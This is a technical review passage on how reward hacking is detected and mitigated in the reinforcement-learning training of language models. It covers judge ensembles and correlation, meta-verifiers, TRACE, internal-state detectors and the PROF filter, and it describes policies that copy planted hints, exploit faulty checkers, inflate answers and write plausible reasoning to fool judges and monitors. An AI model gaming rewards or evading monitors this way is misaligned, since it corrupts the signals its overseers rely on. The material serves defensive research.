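The clean judge in these experiments is an ideal second judge because it lacks the one bias that matters. In practice nobody knows which bias that is, so researchers have tried combining several judges in the hope that their errors differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did this with reward models that learn from preferences between responses. A much larger reward model supplied the preferences and served as the true reward. Each ensemble had five models that differed only in their random seeds, and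 the researchers compared three ways to combine the scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

Under the worst-case score, the policy gains nothing by fooling some of the models if one still gives a low score. The variance-penalised score subtracts points for disagreement among the models. Invented scores show how the two differ when λ = 0.5.

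| Five scores for a response | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 (one model is wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 (all are wrong) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When Coste and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, even after they mislabelled a quarter of the preferences. Using the mean score did lead to some over-optimisation with those labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

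None of the three rules helps in the case in the last row of the table. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that this case is common. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But as a policy trained against one of them, the reward models increasingly disagreed about its responses, especially reward models from different pretraining runs. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore reveal that a policy is producing responses that the reward models score unreliably.

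Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also worked better. In a summarisation task, summaries that such an ensemble picked from many candidates beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. But some hacks scored well with every member. A policy trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half its answers, although only about 8% of responses in the preference data contained them. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The members agreed about these outputs, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles express uncertainty well about borderline cases, but that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on outputs far from their training data.

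*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later supports this by proving that a larger ensemble removes independent errors but converges on the bias its members share. The policy then learns that bias.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The benefit of a panel depends on the correlation between its members' errors. Suppose n judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ², and any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

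$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\left(1+(n-1)r\right)}{n}$$

Averaging m independent judges would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With r = 0, nine judges count as nine, and with r = 1 they count as one. If nine judges carry two votes, then

$$r=\frac{9/2-1}{8}\approx 0.44$$

Adding judges helps little at that level of correlation, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.3.

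The finding about nine judges that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine models came from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. On three datasets, they judged how short statements relate, for example whether one follows from another or contradicts it, and the study counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) repeated the measurement with ten open-weight judges and found somewhat less correlation.

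| Judges and task | Mean correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Nine judges, SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Nine judges, AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 |
| Nine judges, RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| Ten open-weight judges | about 0.21 (from the formula) | 3.51 |

On MNLI, the majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual accuracy but made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

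Some of the shared "errors" on the first three datasets may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about them too. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has fixed correct answers.

Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's data, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and a panel with one judge from each family had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering slightly increased the correlation. Weighting votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error pattern, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Gupta and Joshi mention another method that did better by modelling what the judges have in common, but neither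 study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

These results make the panel in the rubric study seem less independent than one would expect from models built by three different developers. Kohli's judges included older models from the same developers, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the correlations between them were 0.52, 0.59 and 0.60. By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.4 independent votes, so a unanimous rejection by such a panel is closer to one independent judgment than to three, though newer models marking rubrics may behave differently.

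High agreement between judges is also weak evidence of accuracy. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs about whether an agent had hacked its reward. People then labelled a small set of cases, most of them deliberately chosen to be difficult. Where the two models agreed, the human label matched theirs in 18 of 23 cases (78%). These cases are too difficult to represent the models' overall accuracy, but they show that both models can be wrong where a second opinion is most needed.

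### Checking a judge's criticisms

Instead of voting, a second judge can check whether the faults reported by the first judge are real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key.

Their verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, training rewarded it for matching an expert's score s, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|. If the expert had given a proof 0, the verifier earned full reward for also giving 0, even if it had invented the fault. In this report's terms, the expert's score was an outcome evaluator for the verifier's work, because the reward depended on the verifier's score and not on whether the faults it listed were real.

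The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_format checks the layout. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with an invented fault now earns little or nothing.

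The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and training had rewarded the verifier for scoring well with it, so part of the rise could come from exploiting the meta-verifier's errors. Expert grading of the finished system's proofs is better evidence. Experts gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, although that result reflects the whole system, not just the meta-verifier.

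Shao and colleagues also used the two models to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a fault. An analysis is accepted if most of its checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are accepted, the proof receives that score. If the checks confirm no faults, it receives full marks. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

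Meta-verification can only remove criticisms, much as TinyV could only overturn rejections, so it reduces false alarms but cannot find a fault that the verifier missed. Repeated analyses help if the misses are random. A verifier that detects a fault 20% of the time has an 83% chance of detecting it at least once in eight attempts. If the verifier cannot detect the fault at all, the chance stays at zero, and the proof is labelled with a full score in the training data.

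How strict the second judge should be depends on which mistake is worse. The instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tell validators to treat each reported error as a hypothesis and to consider wrongly failing a solution worse than missing an error. That suits a system meant to avoid false accusations. For a reward, the opposite priority is often safer, because a policy can learn to repeat whatever is wrongly approved. Extra information also makes the check stronger. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the meta-verifier compares the reported errors with an expert's notes on the same proof, so it can also penalise a verifier for missing the first fatal error.

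### Judges become less reliable as policies improve

A judge that is accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge mentioned earlier, rejected 68% of wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer, so differences in the problems don't explain the gap.

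Weaker models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. Stronger models tend to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The solution reads well, and the judge approves it. Using a better judge did not solve the problem. GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for filtering strong models' solutions.

This can cancel much of the benefit of a better policy. Suppose a policy's error rate falls from 60% to 20% while the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers falls from 68% to 17%. The share of all solutions that are wrong but approved hardly changes:

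$$0.60\times 0.32\approx 19\% \qquad\qquad 0.20\times 0.83\approx 17\%$$

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Training could make the decline worse, because it favours the errors that a particular judge approves. Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, that a verifier can agree with people on ordinary rollouts and still fail on the ones that training moves the policy towards.

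However, a judge's score on the policy's latest outputs can fall even if the judge has not become worse. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) describes a judge that checks one component of a task but is audited against success on the whole task. For example, a judge might check arithmetic. Once the policy stops making arithmetic mistakes, its remaining failures have other causes, and the judge's verdicts no longer predict them. The judge is as accurate as before, so replacing it would be a mistake. To tell whether the judge has become worse, an audit needs labels for the arithmetic and a fixed set of test cases that still contains arithmetic errors.

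### What makes a second judge informative

The rubric study shows directly that asking judges a different question can reveal more than using a different model as the judge. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's responses as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

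The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. A bias towards brevity in the panel could also have contributed, but language-model judges more often favour long answers. No panel using the same rubric would have detected this problem, however many independent votes it had.

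A method that doesn't involve a judge at all can also help. The same researchers measured how far the policy had absorbed the rubric by comparing its behaviour with and without the rubric in its prompt. They sampled responses o with the rubric visible, then calculated how probable the policy found each one in both conditions:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\right]$$

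Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel reward's peak. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the judge's own reward gave no reason to stop training. Measuring the gap takes far less compute than running a panel, but it depends on the same rubric and would miss faults in that rubric.

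Extra information helps only if the judge uses it well. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that evaluates agents operating graphical interfaces and can probe the environment for evidence missing from the agent's record. Training the judge to request these probes properly reduced failed requests from 16.6% to 3.2% and wrong rejections from 10.0% to 4.6%. The trained judge also agreed with a program that checked the result more often than an untrained version did, by 4.2 points in the first half of the policy's training and 3.2 in the second.

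A second judge also can't be part of the reward, or the policy will learn to exploit its weaknesses too. Even when it is left out, the policy may learn to fool it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained on reasoning judges also learned to fool the "gold" judge used as the reference. Some experiments, described in a later section, avoid this by using an exact verifier as the reference, but most open-ended tasks don't have one.

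*VeriFine* (2026), which trains models to reason about physical environments, uses people to correct the training judge, which provides the reward. It measures progress with a separate, fixed judge built from human annotations and given reference answers. If the training judge's scores rise without a matching rise in the fixed judge's scores, or if progress stalls, people review uncertain and inconsistent cases from the newest policy. The training judge then learns from their verdicts on both good and bad responses.

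## Finding hidden shortcuts when the written steps look sound

A policy can get a correct answer from a shortcut and write plausible reasoning for it. The outcome evaluator then approves the answer and the process evaluator approves the steps, so there is no disagreement to investigate. Adding more judges helps little if they all read the same convincing text. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that measures how much of the reasoning the policy needs to reach its answer, regardless of how convincing that reasoning is.

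The test, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. A policy that has to work out an answer usually can't give it until late in its reasoning, while one that found the answer in the prompt can give it almost immediately.

### How TRACE works

The policy first writes a complete response. The researchers then cut the reasoning short at several points and insert text that makes the policy answer at once. In mathematics they sample five answers at each cut and record the share that earns the reward. In coding they generate one program and record the share of tests it passes. If r(p) is the average reward when the policy keeps a share p of its reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

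$$\text{TRACE}=\int_0^1 r(p)\,dp$$

The reward here is the proxy reward, including any loopholes. If a faulty checker accepts every negative number, an early negative answer counts as a success.

The invented rewards below show how the score behaves. Each is the share of five forced answers that pass.

| Response | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, solved honestly | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |
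| Hard problem, answer copied from the prompt | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Easy problem, solved honestly | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

With straight lines between the points, the first score is

$$0.25\times\left(\tfrac{0}{2}+0+0.2+0.6+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)=0.325$$

Wang, Joshi and colleagues use the policy's average score before training as the threshold for suspicious scores. At that stage the policy solves mainly the easiest problems, which take little reasoning. If it later needs even less reasoning on harder problems, it is probably not solving them. With a threshold of 0.45, TRACE would correctly flag the copied answer in the table but also flag the easy problem.

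An average is a low threshold for raising an alarm, since some of the untrained policy's honest answers will score above it. The researchers suggest using a percentile instead but did not test one.

### Experiments with planted loopholes

The researchers trained models on problems with a known loophole, either in the prompt or in the program that gives the reward.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the reward |
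|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the question, like a problem number | Any negative answer passes |
| Coding | The prompt contains a correct program and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

The researchers identified responses that depended on a loophole by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one, or by checking the response again with the faulty rule removed. They counted a response as a hack if it earned the reward only with the loophole. This labelling method requires knowing the loophole in advance, but TRACE does not.

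One problem is to find the most carrots a horse can earn by moving around a chessboard. The correct answer, 0, appears before the question as a hint. The trained model calculates a gain of 2 carrots, then considers whether the route is possible and concludes that the maximum is 0. It is moving towards the hint, although it looks like it is correcting its own mistake.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with language-model judges that read the full response and looked for signs of a shortcut. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B in coding. The table gives approximate F1 scores for detecting hacks in a 3-billion-parameter model's responses.

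| Training data | TRACE | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hint in every prompt | near 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics, loophole in part of the data | above 0.8 | lower than TRACE |
| Coding, solution in every prompt | 0.6 | below 0.1 |

Even with no false alarms, a judge with an F1 of 0.1 would find only about one hack in twenty. Most of the copied programs therefore passed both the unit tests and the judge.

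TRACE's advantage over the judge is smaller than these numbers suggest. TRACE can rerun the policy with the hint still in the prompt and check each answer with the reward program, while the judge has only the text. Some of the hacks were also visible in that text. In one response, a model trained with the negative-number loophole derives n = 22 and then answers −22. A judge instructed to compare the answer with the last line of the reasoning should notice the mismatch.

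The near-perfect result in mathematics also has a simpler explanation than skill at recognising hacks. The researchers included correct answers to problems without hints among the honest responses, so a detector could score well by recognising when a hint was available, even if it could not tell whether the model had relied on it.

The judge did better when the model had to do some work to use the shortcut. In one experiment, the hint was a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to use these hints but still got nearly the full reward in the end. Because it had to write the calculation down, the 72-billion-parameter judge could detect the shortcut. TRACE works best on shortcuts that need no written work, so it and the judge complement each other.

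### Tests by other researchers

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran TRACE on three other small-model setups, with eight forced answers at each cut. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or faulty checker but failed without it. The ranges below are AUROC scores across the three models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Shortcut | Mathematics | Coding |
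|---|---|---|
| The prompt attributes the answer to a Stanford professor | 0.70–0.81 | 0.60–0.68 |
| The prompt contains the answer without explanation | 0.88–0.95 | 0.65–0.71 |
| The checker accepts some wrong answers | 0.87–0.94 | 0.68–0.76 |

These results confirm that TRACE works well on unexplained hints in mathematics but much less well in coding. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the coding answers, which makes it harder to estimate what the model would have answered at each point.

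TRACE is also weaker early in training. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested it on math problems with the same problem-number loophole. Before hacking became dominant, around step 20, TRACE's F1 was at most 0.53. It is therefore better at confirming a widespread hack than at catching the first cases, when stopping the run would save the most.

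Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score whole responses detect these shortcuts. They built a balanced set of honest and hint-dependent responses, half of them right and half wrong. Among the responses the reward models accepted, the share that were right exceeded the share that were honest by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in coding. They conclude that reward models favour plausible shortcuts.

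That conclusion is too strong, because honest right answers count towards both shares and cancel out:

$$\text{share right}-\text{share honest}=\frac{\text{hinted right}-\text{honest wrong}}{\text{all accepted}}$$

The gap is positive whenever a reward model accepts more hinted right answers than honest wrong ones. Any reward model that recognises right answers will tend to do that, even if it does not favour shortcuts. But the result does show that these reward models did not reliably screen out shortcuts. When the researchers attached a warning to the responses that their detector had flagged, the reward models accepted a larger share of honest ones.

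### Measuring commitment without a checker

TRACE needs a program that can reward each early answer, which rules out most open-ended tasks. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared early answers with the model's own final answer. They gave a small Qwen model 50 GSM8K problems, once normally and once with the answer in the prompt. They cut its reasoning off at different points, forced five answers at each, and recorded the earliest point at which at least four matched its final answer. The median was 73% of the way through the reasoning without the answer in the prompt and 3% with it. The model reached this point later without the answer in the prompt on 43 of the 50 problems.

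Zhang, Liu and colleagues also avoid repeated sampling. Their detector forces the model to start an answer after each step and measures how concentrated its probabilities are on a few possible next tokens. If the probabilities are concentrated early in the reasoning, the answer is probably already fixed. The detector was about 15 times as fast as TRACE, roughly as accurate in mathematics, and somewhat more accurate in coding.

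These methods detect that an answer is available early, but they don't show that the model needed a shortcut. Shen and colleagues' model solved 40 of the 50 problems without a hint. When it saw the answers to those problems, it committed early even though it could have solved them itself. Only a test that removes or falsifies the hint can show whether the model needed it.

### Easy problems, memorised answers and stronger models

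Honest work can earn reward early when the problem is so easy that the model needs no written reasoning. Shen and colleagues found that on easy problems the model sometimes committed to an answer early both with and without the hint. Honest work can also earn reward early on multiple-choice questions, where a forced guess is often right. Wang, Joshi and colleagues observed that models trained on such questions relied less on their reasoning, and they regard TRACE as a method for problems that require real exploration.

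Double-checking also raises the TRACE score. If a model finds the answer after 30% of its reasoning and spends the other 70% confirming it, its score is about 0.7 even though it used no shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this inflation by comparing the trained and untrained models on questions known to have no loophole, but they have not tried it.

Memorised answers are harder to classify. Forcing an answer before any reasoning is close to the answer-recall probe used on miracle steps, so TRACE will also flag a model that remembers the answer from pretraining, even when the prompt and the checker have no fault. The flag is a false alarm if the true reward stands only for correct answers, but not if it stands for sound reasoning.

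These false alarms will become more common as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models and some changes in architecture, so the ability is likely to keep growing.

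If a model can solve most school-level problems without writing out its reasoning, its honest solutions to them would have TRACE scores near 1, as would copied answers, and no threshold could separate the two. The experiments above used models with at most 14 billion parameters and problems that were hard for them. Testing a frontier model with TRACE would therefore require problems that it cannot solve without written reasoning.

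Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable for the judges that read it, though as of December 2026 it is still useful evidence of how a model reached its answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Other ways to detect unusual behaviour

TRACE is a form of anomaly detection. It defines normal behaviour and flags departures from it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) also framed detecting reward hacking this way, as finding policies that depart from a trusted one. Later researchers looked for unusual activity inside a model and for tampered measurements, where a system makes its sensors report a success that did not happen.

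Distance from a trusted policy is a poor sign of hacking if ordinary training produces it too. Wang, Joshi and colleagues measured this distance with the KL penalty in runs with and without a loophole, and it rose similarly in both. Reasoning length did not distinguish the runs either, but the TRACE score rose only in the run with the loophole.

More recent methods look inside a model. Wang, Pham and colleagues calculate how the policy's parameters would have to change to make each response more likely, and compress the result into a "fingerprint". *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reads the policy's internal state at the end of a response. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines a PRM's internal features instead of the policy's. The methods differ in what they treat as normal and how much labelled data they need.

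| Method | What counts as normal | Score | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | The policy's average effort before training | Area under the reward curve | No labelled hacks, but a program that gives the reward |
| Gradient fingerprints | The group of similar responses that an inspector judges honest | Relative distance from the honest and hacking groups | 16 inspected responses from each of two groups |
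| Internal-state axis | Responses that do the task as intended | Position along an axis from ordinary words to words linked with hacking | 70 matched pairs of hacking and control responses |
| PRM features | All steps except wrong ones with high scores | PRM score averaged over different strengths of the suspect features | Steps labelled by hand as hacking or normal |

In coding, Wang, Pham and colleagues' gradient fingerprint method reached an F1 of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a judge. In mathematics, it detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints they tested. On multiple-choice logic questions, it again scored about 0.8, against 0.6 for TRACE, but GPT-5 supplied the correct labels by reading the reasoning, so this result concerns visible flaws more than hidden ones.

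The method always divides responses into two groups, even if none is a hack, so it depends on accurate inspection of 16 examples from each group. In the experiments, strong language models did this inspection instead of a human. The method also became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the grouping algorithm tends to form groups of similar size.

**Internal states.** Braun and colleagues designed U-Space mainly to measure a model's uncertainty, but also tested it for detecting reward hacking. They used 100 pairs of responses from School of Reward Hacks, in which one response games the stated measure and the other does the task. In one pair, the task is to explain a complex concept to a judge who rates clarity. The hacking response explains photosynthesis and adds that the explanation deserves a high clarity score.

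The researchers fed these responses to three models and averaged the difference in internal state between the two responses in each pair, using 70 pairs. They found the words most closely associated with this average difference, which included "bizarre", "joke", "fake" and "grotesque". They built an axis from those words and used it to score the other 30 pairs.

The AUROC on those 30 pairs was between 0.90 and 0.93 for the three models. With so few pairs, each figure could easily be off by about 0.07. Leaving out all examples of one cheating method at a time and testing on those gave scores between 0.91 and 0.97. Response length alone gave about 0.60.

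This is good evidence that the axis recognises new examples of cheating when the text reads strangely. It worked least well on cheats that read like ordinary text, such as plausible invented citations, and these cheats are the closest to the hidden shortcuts that TRACE targets. Braun and colleagues also say that the axis does not reveal an intention to cheat, because the models were reading responses they had not chosen to write.

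Song and colleagues looked for the internal causes of a PRM's wrong approvals. In their example, the PRM gives a score of 0.973 to a step that requires x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into many features, and kept the features whose average strength differed clearly between wrongly approved steps and all others. They then recalculated each step's score as an average over weak and strong values of those features, so that the features' presence no longer raised the score.

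Using the adjusted scores to guide a search for solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Altering randomly chosen features had almost no effect on scores. The adjustment lowered the scores of wrongly approved steps by only about 0.04 on average, so the impossible step would probably still have scored above 0.9. Even a small change can help because the search only has to rank a better step higher.

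Song and colleagues interpret the features as signs of style, such as favoured phrases. But a feature could also differ between the groups because it responds to wrong steps or to a particular type of problem, and the way they selected the features does not rule this out. The autoencoder has tens of thousands of features per layer, so some would pass the statistical test by chance. The researchers applied the method only to search, so it is unknown whether a policy trained on the adjusted scores would find other weaknesses in the PRM.

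### Why an anomaly is not proof of hacking

Training is supposed to change how a policy behaves, and a better method can look as unusual as a hack. Suppose a policy used to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one by one and then learns the formula n(n + 1)/2. It can now give the answer after one line, and if it goes on to explain the formula at length, its TRACE score rises. Its behaviour has also moved away from the trusted policy's, so both detectors would flag a real improvement.

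A flag is therefore a reason to test the response further. Changing the numbers in the problem distinguishes the formula from a copied answer, because only the formula will still give the right result. If the prompt contains a possible hint, replacing it with a wrong one shows whether the answer changes to match. Rewording the response exposed the policy that had learned to get high scores from a PRM, but it would help less here because these shortcuts do not depend on wording.

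Looking at many flagged responses together can also reveal what they have in common. Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the problem number as the loophole, but failed when the responses were grouped by the judge's verdicts instead.

The experiment shows that TRACE sorted the responses in a useful way. The researchers present this as a way to discover unknown loopholes, but the prompt in their appendix told the language model that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning. A fair test of discovery would leave out that description and include data without any loophole, to see whether the language model invents one.

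Penalising high TRACE scores during training would discourage shortcuts without anyone having to identify them, but it would also discourage efficient solutions. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect the policy to learn to keep its score low while still hacking, although they have not tested this. It is safer to keep TRACE, like a second judge, out of the reward and to do further checks before removing a response from the training data.

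## Removing training samples on which the two evaluators disagree

A training run can produce thousands of rollouts at every step, too many for people to investigate every disagreement. An automatic alternative is to discard the rollouts on which the process and outcome evaluators disagree and train on the rest. Ye and colleagues do this with the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), which uses a PRM to help choose the rollouts the policy learns from, but sets the reward by the answer check alone.

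They give an example of a solution the filter should remove. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to find the smallest number of weighings on a balance that will identify it. The solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, and draws conclusions from which side is heavier. But genuine coins would put 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the balance would tilt anyway. The solution still ends with the right answer, 2, and earns the full reward.

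### What flawed successes add to the reward

Let a be the chance that the policy reasons validly, and e the chance that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds and a right answer earns 1, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=a+e(1-a)=(1-e)\,a+e$$

The term e(1 − a) is the reward from flawed successes. With a = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the average reward is 0.55, and one in eleven rewarded rollouts is flawed.

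Ye and colleagues conclude that a policy can raise its reward without reasoning better. The formula supports this only if training can raise e, for example by teaching the policy to recall answers or guess from patterns. If e is fixed, the reward rises only when a does. Raising e increases the reward most on hard problems, where a is low. An increase of 0.1 in e adds 0.05 to the average reward when a is 0.5, but 0.09 when a is 0.1.

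The researchers' own data suggest that e is not as small as they say. They had Claude audit about 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with right answers. If 40% of all the responses had right answers, which is close to this model's score on MATH-500, then a was about 0.29 and e about 0.15.

### How the filter chooses

The policy generates eight rollouts for each problem, and four of them go into the training update. The PRM scores every step, and PROF averages the scores for each rollout. PROF subtracts 10 from the average if the rollout has only one step or at least 30, which ranks such rollouts below all others with correct answers.

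The program then separates right answers from wrong ones and ranks each group by average step score. It keeps the highest-scoring right answers and the lowest-scoring wrong answers, two of each if it can. Suppose six of the eight rollouts are right, with the following invented scores.

| Rollout | Answer | Average step score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | Right | 0.90 | Yes |
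| 3 | Right | 0.85 | No |
| 4 | Right | 0.80 | No |
| 5 | Right | 0.60 | No |
| 6 | Right | 0.45 | No |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.70 | Yes |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.30 | Yes |

If GRPO used all eight rollouts, each right answer would have an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. With the four that remain, the advantages are +1 and −1. Rollout 1's better steps do not give it a higher advantage than rollout 2, and training neither rewards nor penalises the four discarded rollouts.

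Ranking the groups separately matters because wrong solutions often contain many correct steps. Rollout 7, for example, is wrong but scores higher than two of the right answers. When Ye and colleagues ranked all rollouts together, the filter removed too many wrong answers and performed worst of the versions they compared.

The rule for keeping a balanced set, however, prevents PROF from removing flawed successes on problems that the policy rarely solves, where they tend to be most common. If only two of the eight rollouts are right, both stay in the training data, however weak their steps. If all eight are right, the four that PROF keeps have the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal.

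A simpler version of PROF ranks only the right answers and chooses the wrong ones at random. (Anyone implementing the full version should note that the paper's formula multiplies the scores of wrong answers by −1. Taken literally, this would keep the wrong answers with the strongest steps, the opposite of what the abstract describes.)

### Most of the discarded solutions are sound

To test the filter, Ye and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct answers in their audited sample. This removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would remove about 50%.

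| Of 1,000 right answers | Flawed | Sound | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 263 | 737 | 26% |
| Discarded | 173 | 327 | 35% |
| Kept | 90 | 410 | 18% |

About two thirds of the discarded solutions are sound, and nearly a fifth of the kept ones are flawed. The filter rejects 66% of flawed solutions but also 44% of sound ones, so it would be a poor way to judge a single solution. In training, wrong rejections matter less because another sound solution to the same problem can often replace the discarded one.

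The 65.88% may also overstate how well the filter separates solutions to the same problem, which is the only comparison PROF makes in training. If the researchers ranked the whole sample together, some of the separation could come from differences in difficulty between problems, since hard problems tend to have both lower PRM scores and more flawed successes.

### Effects on accuracy

The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. In the "rewards added" runs, each rollout's reward was its outcome reward plus 0.8 times its average step score.

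| Policy | GRPO | Rewards added | PROF, right answers only | PROF, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The gain for the 7-billion-parameter model is modest and uneven. Its score on AMC 2023 rose from 64.4 to 70.9, which accounts for 1.3 points of the 1.8-point average gain, while its score on AIME 2024 fell from 20.6 to 17.5. The results don't include a range across repeated runs. They may also contain a copying error, because four of the five scores for the version that filters only right answers are identical to those of a variant that doesn't balance right and wrong answers.

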